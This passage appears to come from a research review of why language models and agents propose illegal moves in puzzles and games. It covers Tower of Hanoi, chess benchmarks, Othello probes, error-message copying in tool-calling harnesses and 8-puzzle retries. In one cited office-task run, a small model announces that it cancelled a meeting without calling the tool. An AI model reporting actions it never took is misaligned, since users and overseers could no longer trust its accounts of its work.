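Su and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 in an environment of this kind. The agent moved one disk per tool call and saw the new position after each move. The environment blocked illegal moves, and a second tool let the agent end the game. The agents still did worse than the same models did when writing whole solutions, and their success rates collapsed at a smaller number of disks.

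The agents failed by looping. Su and colleagues looked at continuations of two and three moves and found that, at eight disks, an agent returning to an earlier position reused a continuation it had already played from there about 40% of the time. A player choosing at random among three legal moves would repeat its last two-move continuation on one return in nine and its last three-move continuation on one in 27, although the odds rise with further visits. The agents repeated themselves far more often than chance would predict. Su and colleagues call this "deterministic", which seems too strong, since a player whose choice depended only on the position would repeat itself every time.

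The environment executed the moves in these loops, so the loops are not evidence that the agents kept proposing illegal moves. Su and colleagues don't report, in the main results or the appendix, how many illegal moves the agents proposed.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns, each working out the position from its partner's latest moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

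Su and colleagues suggest that playing step by step makes things worse because a model writing a whole solution can recite one from its training data, which is harder when it has to choose each move separately. Their prompt, which includes the full seven-move solution for three disks, may also have contributed. An agent that plays those seven moves in the four-disk puzzle breaks no rule, but it stacks the three smaller disks on the target peg, where disk 4 needs to go.

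The experiment covers two models with a single run per setting, so chance could account for some of the differences. Su and colleagues also compare the agents with a perfect player and a random one, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two players choose their moves with the same probabilities and 1 when their choices never overlap. The agents diverged further from both players as the number of disks grew, which Su and colleagues interpret as a sign of fixed habits. Sparse data could produce part of that result. A random player observed only once in a position with three legal moves appears to choose the same move every time, which would give a divergence of 0.46 from its true move probabilities. Larger puzzles have more positions, so an agent may visit many of them only once or twice.

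### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to complete all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk solution without an error. They asked for one move per prompt and gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move did not move disk 1, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

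Roughly one in 1,000 replies of normal length was wrong. These errors can include legal moves that departed from the strategy, so the rate of illegal proposals was at most about one in 1,000. In preliminary tests on single steps, adding disks barely changed the error rate. This supports the view that, for a model given the strategy and the current position, a larger puzzle takes more steps but each step is no harder.

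An error rate of one in 1,000 would still have ruined the attempt. The chance of 1,048,575 correct moves in a row is 0.999^1,048,575, which is less than 1 in 10^455. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several replies for each step and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors go to a single wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

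1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. The experiment used a lead of three.

The formula assumes that errors on different samples are independent. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer for a particular position, more votes make that answer more likely to win. To reduce this risk, Meyerson and colleagues discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens. Discarding these replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

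Voting alone can't be credited for the difference from the looping agents, because GPT-4.1 mini also had a strategy in its prompt and no long history to read, while the agents of Su and colleagues had to find their own strategy and received every earlier move. No experiment here changes one of these factors at a time. A strategy may not be enough, since *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models writing whole solutions did not benefit from an explicit algorithm. A model that knows the strategy can still choose the wrong move if it has lost track of the disks.

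One of the rare errors in the published transcripts occurred at step 539,011. The top disks were disk 8 on the first peg, disk 1 on the second, with disk 2 beneath it, and disk 3 on the third. The model listed all three top disks correctly. It then looked for moves that did not involve disk 1 and counted three, but two of them took disk 2 out from under disk 1. The only legal one was disk 3 onto disk 8. The prompt included an instruction to expect a single legal move, so the model noticed the contradiction and checked its work repeatedly, but it made the same mistake each time. It settled on moving disk 2 and reached the token limit before finishing its answer. The model failed to apply the prompt's rule against moving a buried disk, even though it had just written that disk 1 was on top.

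Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, more than any other step. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top, which appeared in the prompt as a list starting with 14. The prompt showed the order of these lists only through an example. In two sampled replies, the model took 14 to be the top disk and proposed moving disk 13 onto it. The move was illegal because disk 13 would have landed on disk 2. Both replies applied the size rule correctly, since disk 13 may go on disk 14, but they read the list from the wrong end.

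## Whether the model lacks the rule or has lost the position: evidence from chess and other games

At step 10,241 of the million-move Hanoi run, a model applied the size rule correctly to a stack it had read upside down. A log of rejected moves would look the same if the model lacked the rule. Chess makes these cases easier to tell apart, because researchers can test a model separately on the rules, the position and the effect of a move, and check every answer with a program.

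### Four explanations for one illegal move

Chess software usually describes a position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters stand for Black's, and digits give the number of consecutive empty squares. In the position 4r1k1/8/8/8/8/8/4B3/4K3, Black has a rook on e8 and a king on g8, White has a bishop on e2 and a king on e1, and it is White's turn. The bishop is the only piece between the rook and White's king, and a player may not expose their own king to attack, so the bishop can't move. White's only legal moves are king moves to d1, d2, f1 or f2.

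Suppose a model moves the bishop to b5, which illegally exposes its king. It may have settled on a king move in its reasoning and then written the wrong move in its answer. It may not know that exposing the king is illegal. It may have miscounted the empty squares at the start of the FEN and put the rook on d8, which would make the bishop move legal. Or it may know the rule and have the position right, but not have checked the move.

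| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or garbled output | Compare the answer with the reasoning, or ask for the move in a second notation | The intended move is legal |
| Ignorance of the rule | State the rule in the prompt | The error disappears, in new positions too |
| Wrong picture of the position | Ask for a list of the pieces, or supply one | The model's list is wrong, or a correct list removes the error |
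| Known rule not applied | Ask separately whether the move is legal, or for all legal moves | The model rejects the move it has just played |

None of these tests fully separates lacking the rule from losing the position. Stating the rule can prompt a model to use a rule it had already learned, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model lacked it, although a lack of improvement counts against that explanation. Listing all legal moves correctly requires both the rules and the position, so a wrong list doesn't show which one is missing.

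Asking a model for the position that follows a legal move helps show whether it lacks the rule or has lost the position. To answer, the model has to know where the pieces are and how the move changes them, but it doesn't have to judge legality. If it updates the board correctly but can't list the legal moves, it probably has the position right and is failing to apply the rules.

### Retries in Game Arena

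In the chess games run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the model receives the current position in FEN and all earlier moves on every turn, but no list of legal moves. If its move is invalid, the harness reports this without giving a reason, and the model loses the game after three failed retries. Each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour.

| Model | Average retries per game |
|---|---|
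| Best-performing Gemini 3 model | under 0.2 against every opponent |
| GPT-5.2 | usually well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast | roughly 0.5 to 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | more than 5, often more than 10 |

The paper's text gives these as averages per game, but they are labelled "per turn" in a figure caption. The highest averages can only be per game, because a turn allows at most three retries.

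The retry counts include badly formatted moves as well as illegal ones. The required format is the same on every turn, so pure format errors should be about as common early as late. But in games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. A cause that operates equally in both halves could account for at most twice that share, or 20–40% of the retries, so most must come from something that gets worse as the game goes on.

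Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that models have memorised standard openings and that later positions are more complex. They also tried starting each game from one of 20 popular openings, and the pattern of retries stayed similar. But these openings consisted of only one move by each side, so the games still began from familiar positions.

The harness supplies the current position on every turn, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation for illegal moves. A model can still misread the FEN (the text notation for the position), or rely on the move history and reconstruct the board wrongly.

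One frequent error was leaving the king in check. The model may not know that it has to answer a check, or it may just as easily have overlooked the attacking piece. A player in check also has few legal moves, so a careless choice is more likely to be illegal than in an ordinary position. The most helpful figure would be the share of checks that each model answered legally. A model that ignored the rule would get out of check only by luck, so one that answers nine checks in ten clearly has some grasp of it.

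The number of retries the same model needed also varied widely between opponents and was closely related to the opponent's strength. Because a change of opponent changes the positions but not the rules, a retry rate from one set of games is a poor measure of how well a model knows chess. The variation could still reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, since a strong opponent gives check more often and would expose a gap about check.

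### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* varied the kind of position, using 500 legal positions of each of three kinds and asking the models for a single move in each. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at least 1,000 times in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
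| Reached by ten random moves from each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Answers with no readable move count as illegal here. Claude Opus 4.6 gave such answers in 14.4% of all its positions, and they make up 216 of its 456 answers counted as illegal. Even if all 216 came from the random placements, at least 29% of its answers there were readable moves that broke the rules. Gemini 3 Flash gave only seven unreadable answers, so readable illegal moves account for almost all of its rise.

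The paper argues that an agent that has internalised the rules should not break them more often in unfamiliar positions, because the rules are the same everywhere. I agree that the rules don't change, but I think the argument overlooks that the model also has to read the position correctly. The FEN of a common opening contains whole rows that appear in many published games, while a random placement has to be decoded square by square. A model that knew the rules perfectly would still make more illegal moves in random positions if it misread them more often. The paper acknowledges that the random positions also differ in material and threats.

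The results for GPT-5 bear more directly on whether the model lacks the rules. With minimal reasoning, at least 70% of its moves in the random placements were illegal. With moderate reasoning, at most 30% were. The paper's text doesn't state the second rate, but the limit follows from the scoring, since each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 points, no move can count as a loss of less than zero, and the average loss was 299.

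Extra reasoning gave the model no new information about chess, so it must already have had the rules in a usable form, at least for most of the positions it got wrong with minimal reasoning. The improvement took a lot of reasoning, about 17,000 tokens per random position, and it doesn't show whether the model used those tokens to read the board more carefully or to check its moves.

### Direct questions about the board

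*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests 15 models on questions of this kind. The benchmark has 3,500 items, and 1,100 of them cover the basic rules. In one task the model lists every legal move in a position, and in another it lists the moves of a single piece. In three more tasks the model receives a starting position and a sequence of 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 single moves, and must give the exact FEN at the end. A single missing or extra move in a list, or a single wrong character in a FEN, makes the answer wrong.

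GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% of the basic-rule items right. The published scores cover only the category as a whole, but fewer than 40 of the 1,100 answers were wrong. Even if all the errors fell in the same task or group of tasks, the model must have got at least 60% on every 100-item task and at least 87% on the three position-updating tasks together. Its true scores are probably well above these minimums. A 2025 model could therefore list legal moves and follow a position quite reliably when that was all it had to do.

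The model still made illegal moves elsewhere in the benchmark, and its errors fit three of the four explanations. Sometimes it put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. Sometimes it read the board correctly but reasoned wrongly about which moves were legal. In other cases its analysis was sound, but it gave a different move as its final answer.

Wen, Tang and Anderson also tested the effect of reading errors by adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. The list contained no rules, only information already in the FEN. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the benchmark's 50 tasks asks for exactly this list, but it makes up only 2.9% of the items, so it can't explain the whole gain. Misreading the position clearly lowers these models' accuracy substantially. However, most of their errors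 remained with the list, and many of the benchmark's questions concern tactics and judgement rather than legality.

### Rules supplied in full

A chess test can't easily rule out ignorance of the rules, because the model has to recall them itself. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the rules. They used 35 games, including chess and checkers, each described in a logical language that specifies the starting position, the legal actions and the effect of every action. They computed the correct answers with an exact simulator.

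The table gives the share of answers that were completely correct.

| Model | Next position, all games | All legal actions, all games | Position after five steps, all games | Next position, chess | All legal actions, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 85% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 80% | 0% |
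| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 15% | 0% |

In chess, the three stronger models nearly always worked out the next position but almost never produced the full list of legal moves. They were given both the rules and the position, so they failed mainly at applying the rules to every possible move.

The 15% figure understates how well Gemini 2.5 Pro judged legality. A middlegame position often has around 30 legal moves, and a model that judged each one correctly 94% of the time, independently, would produce a complete list only 16% of the time. Gemini's lists also overlapped heavily with the correct ones, averaging 0.783, where 1 is a perfect match. The scoring rules give zero to an answer that contains an illegal action. If they apply to this task, as their wording suggests, at least 78% of its chess lists contained no illegal moves, and most of the failures were omissions. Omissions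 do much less harm in play, where an agent needs only one legal move per turn.

As in Tower of Hanoi, small errors accumulate. If each update is correct 95.6% of the time and errors are independent, the position will still be correct after five updates 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was correct 73.4% of the time. An agent that keeps its own record of the board could therefore start proposing illegal moves after a few turns, even if it rarely gets a single update wrong.

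A raw score can wrongly suggest that a model doesn't understand a game. In Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% of the five-step positions right, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100%. Świechowski and colleagues report that Pro identified the relevant facts correctly but repeatedly put the brackets in the wrong places.

### Impossible positions and imaginary kings

Another way to test knowledge of the rules is to present a position that breaks them. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 500 impossible chess positions, such as boards with two White kings, no Black king or a White pawn on the first row. They prompted the models to check each position and leave the evaluation blank if it was illegal.

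Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of the positions, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Kimi's figure includes 41 calls that failed for technical reasons, and it rejected 80.6% of the positions it answered. Only Gemini reasoned before answering, which may have helped it.

These figures need a control, because a model that rejected every position would score 100%. In another part of the experiment, which provides one, Hu and colleagues took 500 legal positions without pawns and rotated the board 180 degrees. The rotated positions are also legal, because they contain no pawns, whose direction of travel depends on their colour. The six models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated boards they were shown (46%), compared with 355 of the originals (12%).

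In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases, the model stated that the position was illegal or impossible. In 818, the reason it gave was that one side had more than one king. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported White kings on both d1 and e1. All of these boards had exactly one king of each colour.

This is one of the clearest cases of a model that has the rule but has lost the position. The models were right that a side may not have two kings, but they misread the board. In most of the rotated positions, White's king stood on one of the two rows where Black's pieces usually start, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the models are used to FEN strings in their normal arrangement. The researchers made the positions by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns, which made them odd in other ways. The unrotated originals had the same oddities, but the models rejected far fewer of them.

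The imaginary kings also make the headline rejection rates weaker evidence. A blank evaluation of an impossible position counts as a success whatever the reason, so some successes may come from misreadings that happened to produce the right verdict.

### Illegal moves and world models

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus take illegal chess moves as evidence that language models lack a world model, which here means an internal representation of a situation and of how actions change it. They argue that a program that kept track of the board and knew the rules would not try to move a pinned bishop.

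The imaginary kings show one weakness in the inference. A system can represent the board and the rules but still build the representation incorrectly from a piece of text. Marcus's side can reasonably answer that a representation that fails when someone turns the board around is not much of a world model. The dispute is then partly about how reliable a representation has to be to count as one.

Researchers have studied this question by examining the internal activity of small networks trained only on game moves. The best-known example, OthelloGPT (2023), learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. Later researchers found that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could identify the contents of the squares. Changing that activity could also change the network's next move.

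In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether a network represents the rules of Othello as well as the board. In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square and trap a line of the opponent's discs. The researchers divided illegal moves into discs placed on occupied squares, discs that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds of violation apart. The network gave illegal moves little probability, although the figure rose during the game to 7.1% at move 58.

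They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's internal activity shifts from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% with a better way of representing the activity, compared with 50% by chance.

These results are good evidence that the network contains information about legality, but they don't establish that it uses this information to choose moves. Cao and colleagues leave that causal question to later work. If the information were present but unused, the network would be like a player who knows the rule but doesn't apply it.

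Work on chess gives some reason to think this happens. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small networks on chess games and then tried to make them play illegal moves. An opponent playing White picks the legal moves most likely to cause an illegal reply. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

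None of the 24 networks was sound, but soundness is a very strict standard. A single illegal move in any game is enough to fail it, and human players would fail it too. The size of the opponent's effect is more informative than the failure itself. One network, trained in the ordinary way on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the network's own preferred legal moves. This rose to 67% when White played random legal moves, and to 97% when White aimed for illegal replies.

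Balogh and Jelasity also used a probe to read the board from each network, and had another opponent choose the moves that made the probe's reading most wrong. If the networks relied on the board the probe decoded, corrupting it should have produced many illegal moves. For all 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. They conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing moves. This contradicts some earlier work on Othello, and the difference may depend on the game, the training or the type of probe.

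Vafa and colleagues had already distinguished legal play from a coherent world model in 2024. As Cao and colleagues summarise their findings, a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening and rule it out after another, even when both openings led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A version trained on random games did not have these faults. Near-perfect legality on familiar games can therefore come from learning which moves tend to follow which, so a low rate of illegal moves does not prove that a model has a world model, just as a high rate does not disprove it.

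Longer games also tend to move further from known positions, so the effects of length and unfamiliarity are easy to confuse in such tests. Walker and Lyons (2026) separated the two in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. They trained networks on ten million human games to report the exact position after every move. The largest networks were right 99.95–99.99% of the time on new human games and 96.6–99.0% of the time on random legal games cut to the same lengths. But when the random games ran to their full, longer lengths, one network's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 61.2%, and the best network reached only about 80%.

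Game length reduced that network's accuracy far more than unfamiliar moves did. Some of the drop may have little to do with the pieces, because a position counts as wrong if any of 75 details is wrong. Those details include the move counters, and long games contain counts that are rare in training.

All these networks are tiny by current standards and learned from moves alone. A general language model was also trained on the rules of chess and thousands of explanations of them, and it usually receives the position in its prompt. The small networks are useful because researchers can look inside them, but their failures don't carry over directly to general models. For both kinds of model, neither an illegal move nor a run of legal ones is enough to establish what the model represents.

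### Disguised names and altered rules

Changing the rules of chess should reveal whether a model plays legally because it remembers chess games. For example, a tester can tell the model that bishops now move like knights, then look at moves that are legal under only one of the two rules. A model that keeps moving its bishops diagonally is following remembered play, whereas one that makes errors of every kind, without favouring the old rule, probably has trouble working out the new game.

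In a milder version, Świechowski and colleagues kept the rules but replaced words such as "cell" and "capture" in their game descriptions with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. The models again had to work out the position after five steps.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% |
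| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild and conclude that models can reason without familiar words. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than half the positions exactly right in every version, but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost at least three-quarters of its correct answers. Dictionary words caused the largest loss for all three models, perhaps because their ordinary meanings conflict with their role in the game. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss from placeholders also grew with the number of steps, from 9 percentage points after one step to 18 after ten. Familiar names seem to help a model keep track of the position as well as recall the rules.

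The same study contains an accidental test of altered rules. The written description of a trading game called Farmers leaves out two common-sense rules, so a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold. The simulator follows the description as written, but the models added the missing rules, so the positions they produced were wrong by the simulator's standard. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules. The model could read the rules correctly when asked about them, even though it followed a more sensible set when it simulated the game.

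In Battlebrushes, which allows movement in only four directions, models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. Świechowski and colleagues suspect the complexity of the game's description caused this, because it defines adjacent squares separately from legal moves. In Ge and colleagues' Swap puzzle, models made a related mistake by following the stricter rules of an ordinary sliding puzzle.

In these cases the models followed slightly different rules from those in the prompt. As in Swap, this leads to rejected moves only where the model's version of a rule is looser than the real one. Local rules in a company's booking system often differ from common practice, so for an agent working there, this may be a more realistic danger than not knowing the rules at all.

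### Rules that the model has to discover

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has no written rules, so the player has to discover the goal and what the actions do by trial and error. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* cites these results in its survey of the evidence against generalisation.

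That evidence was soon out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The chess and game-description results above come from models released no later than early 2026, so their error rates are not a reliable measure of current systems' limits.

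A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules from the results of its own actions, so a general inability to learn rules is unlikely to explain its illegal moves elsewhere. The 30-point gap between the two setups also suggests that the code around the model greatly affects how well it works out the rules.

The ARC-AGI-3 score is much weaker evidence about how a model handles a rejected action. It combines exploring, remembering, planning and correcting mistakes in one number, so two agents with the same score could differ greatly in how often they retry an action that has just failed. An action that achieves nothing may also be a sensible experiment in an unknown game, unlike repeating a rejected chess move when the rules are known and the position hasn't changed.

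## What the model does after a rejection: correction, repetition and giving up

A rejection, even a bare "invalid", rules out one action, so the agent should be less likely to choose it again. But the standard harness keeps the rejected action in the transcript word for word, and language models tend to repeat text they have just read. An agent that makes the same illegal move twice may therefore know the rule but be copying its earlier mistake.

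### Copying and the error message

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, a different paper from *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured the effects of copying and of the error message separately. The central quantity is the corrective gain. It compares how likely the model is to write the failed action before the attempt and after the harness has recorded the failure. If C is the prompt before the attempt, a the failed action, o the error message and C + (a, o) the prompt with both added, then

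G = ln P(a | C) − ln P(a | C + (a, o)).

The gain is positive if the record made the failed action less likely, as intended, and negative if it made a repeat more likely. Suppose a Tower of Hanoi agent would write the illegal move "A to B" with probability 0.02 before trying it, and with probability 0.10 after the environment has rejected it. The gain is ln(0.02/0.10), or about −1.6 nats. A rise of one nat in log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

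To split the gain, Gumaan used a third prompt, in which a neutral acknowledgement n, such as "Call recorded.", follows the failed action:

copying term = ln P(a | C + (a, n)) − ln P(a | C)

meaning term = ln P(a | C + (a, o)) − ln P(a | C + (a, n))

The two terms add up to −G. If the Hanoi agent repeated the move with probability 0.15 after the neutral acknowledgement, the copying term would be ln(0.15/0.02), or 2.0, and the meaning term would be ln(0.10/0.15), or −0.4. The meaning of the error message would then have made a repeat less likely, but not by enough to cancel the effect of the copied text.

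Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. In one setting, the models called tools in a simulated office, for example to find a contact or book a meeting. In the other, three of the models repaired short Python programs, and the error messages came from Python itself. Gumaan created the failed actions by damaging correct ones, rather than using the models' own mistakes. The damage included dropping an argument, misspelling a tool's name or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expects 2026-09-19. Every model therefore faced the same failures, and Gumaan could read the probabilities directly from the model without sampling any replies.

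On the tool calls, the average gain was negative for all six models, and at least 90% of each model's cases were negative. The average was −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token, so recording the failure made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. The gain per token was similar for program repair. Gumaan also compared four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls.

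These numbers partly reflect how Gumaan built the test. The models would hardly ever have written the damaged calls themselves, so the probabilities started near zero and had a lot of room to rise. A model's own mistakes start with much higher probabilities. If a model gives an action a probability of 0.6, that probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1.7, so the gain can't fall below about −0.5.

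The models also differed in how often they repeated a failed call exactly. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely next token, they did so in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for the Qwen2.5 model, and zero for the other two.

Gumaan concludes that the harness is at fault, not the models' grasp of error messages. The experiment supports the claim about the harness better than the claim about the models. In another comparison, the transcript falsely reported that the failed call had succeeded. The models were on average 0.8 nats more likely to repeat the call after the error message than after this false report. A model that made good use of error messages would be much less likely to repeat the call after the error message. In program repair, the message did discourage repeats slightly, but for one SmolLM2 model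 it reduced the tendency to repeat by less than one nat, while copying increased it by 71. These models copy strongly and also make very little use of the information that a call has failed.

Gumaan then varied the record of the failure for two of the models. The probability of a repeat barely changed when the error message named the argument the model should have used, when the message was a single phrase, or when an instruction not to repeat failed calls was added. Further failures of the same call made it more likely. A second failure added 3.3 nats to its log-probability, and a third brought the increase to 4.0.

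Removing the text of the call helped far more. Across the six models, 76% of the effect disappeared when the harness replaced the call with a short description of what had gone wrong. In the two-model test, a bare note that the first attempt had failed worked slightly better than the description, so the benefit seems to come from removing the call rather than from how the description is worded.

### Six ways to handle a failed call

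Gumaan tested whether this matters when a model makes its own mistakes by giving 24 office tasks to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had at most six steps per task and used greedy decoding. The table compares six harnesses.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that use up their steps and contain a repeat | Tasks solved |
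|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keeps both and adds an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Deletes both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps both but blocks the model from writing the same text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses the description and the block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |

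Deleting the failure led to by far the most repetition, because it restores the prompt that produced the mistake, and under greedy decoding the same prompt produces the same reply. With a six-step limit, an agent that succeeds on its first step and then repeats one failed call until its steps run out makes five failures, four of which are repeats. That is 80%, so the measured rate is about as high as the limit allows. An agent that samples its replies could write something different from the same prompt, so this result may not apply to it. The ALFWorld experiments on accumulated failures, covered later, test deletion in another setting.

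Blocking the exact text of the failed call reduced repetition but didn't make the model change its approach. In one task, the model converted 88 kilometres to miles, but the environment rejected its call to save the answer to a file. In the standard harness, the model sent the same rejected call five times. With the block in place, it made no exact repeats, but it only added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument and got no closer to saving the file.

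Neither the block nor the description raised the success rate. The model solved 10 tasks in the standard harness, 10 with the block and 8 with the description. Gumaan writes at one point in the discussion that the description improved success, but the model solved two fewer tasks with it. The model solved the most tasks, 14, when it was instructed not to repeat, although the instruction's effect on repetition couldn't be distinguished from chance. With only 24 tasks, I wouldn't read much into any of these differences in success. The model also had problems that no record of failures could fix. In 18% of its actions it wrote prose instead of a call, for instance announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to do so.

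The effect was weaker in larger models, but Gumaan tested only one of the four families, SmolLM2, at more than one size. Its average gain on tool calls was −23.9 nats in the smallest model, −18.6 in the middle one and −13.9 in the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, which would suggest that the problem disappears in large models.

Gumaan explicitly rejects that extrapolation. Leaving out one model at a time puts the crossing point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion parameters, and the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion. Results from six small models can't show whether copying would keep weakening as models grow or error messages would start to have more influence. The experiment gives very little evidence about how often a frontier model repeats a rejected action.

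### Restarting larger models in the 8-puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested retries on larger models using the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3-by-3 grid. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order, which can always be done in at most 31 moves. The study covered two OpenAI models (GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempted the same 50 puzzles under three prompts: the rules alone, the rules with three worked solutions, and the rules with three examples of a systematic search. The models had to answer with a complete list of moves and could not run code.

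A program played each list of moves until it reached an illegal move or a position that had already occurred. It counted a repeated position as a failure, although the puzzle's rules allow repeats and the rules-only prompt doesn't forbid them. Some of the study's failures are therefore breaches of a rule that the model was never given.

After a failure, the model had up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid position it had reached. Schepanowski and Ling compared three kinds of retry. The first presented the position as a new puzzle and gave no feedback. The second named the error, such as an invalid move of tile 6. The third named the error and gave the length of the shortest solution. The table shows the best results, along with those of a separate test in which the harness offered only legal moves.

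| Model | Best first attempt | Best result after retries | Only legal moves offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% (search examples) | 68% (search examples, error and shortest length) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% (rules alone) | 18% (rules alone, no feedback; also search examples, error and shortest length) | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% (rules alone) | 18% (worked solutions, no feedback) | 0% |
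| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-Thinking got its best result with the most informative feedback. With the search examples, it solved 15 puzzles at first and 19 of the remaining 35 after retries. More feedback also helped when the prompt contained only the rules. But when the prompt contained worked solutions, both its success rate and GPT-5-mini's fell as the feedback became more detailed.

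Much of the improvement probably came from more attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best scores without any feedback. A restart also keeps the progress from the failed attempt, which can leave the model with an easier puzzle. In one published run, the shortest remaining solution fell from 22 moves to 16 over several failed attempts. A model can therefore recover after a rejection without learning anything from it.

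The retries also took a lot of time and computation. In its best condition, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves on the puzzles it solved, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves.

Copying can't explain every repeated mistake. In another published run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to slide tile 2 diagonally into the gap, which its prompt explicitly forbade. It received no feedback. When the harness presented the same position as a new puzzle, the model began its answer with the same diagonal move. The retry didn't include the earlier answer, so the model must have arrived at the move again from the position. In its reasoning, it described the move as sliding the tile "up", so it had probably misjudged where the tile was in relation to the gap. A rejection message identifying the move might have helped, but the model could just as easily have misjudged the position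 again.

### When every move on offer is legal

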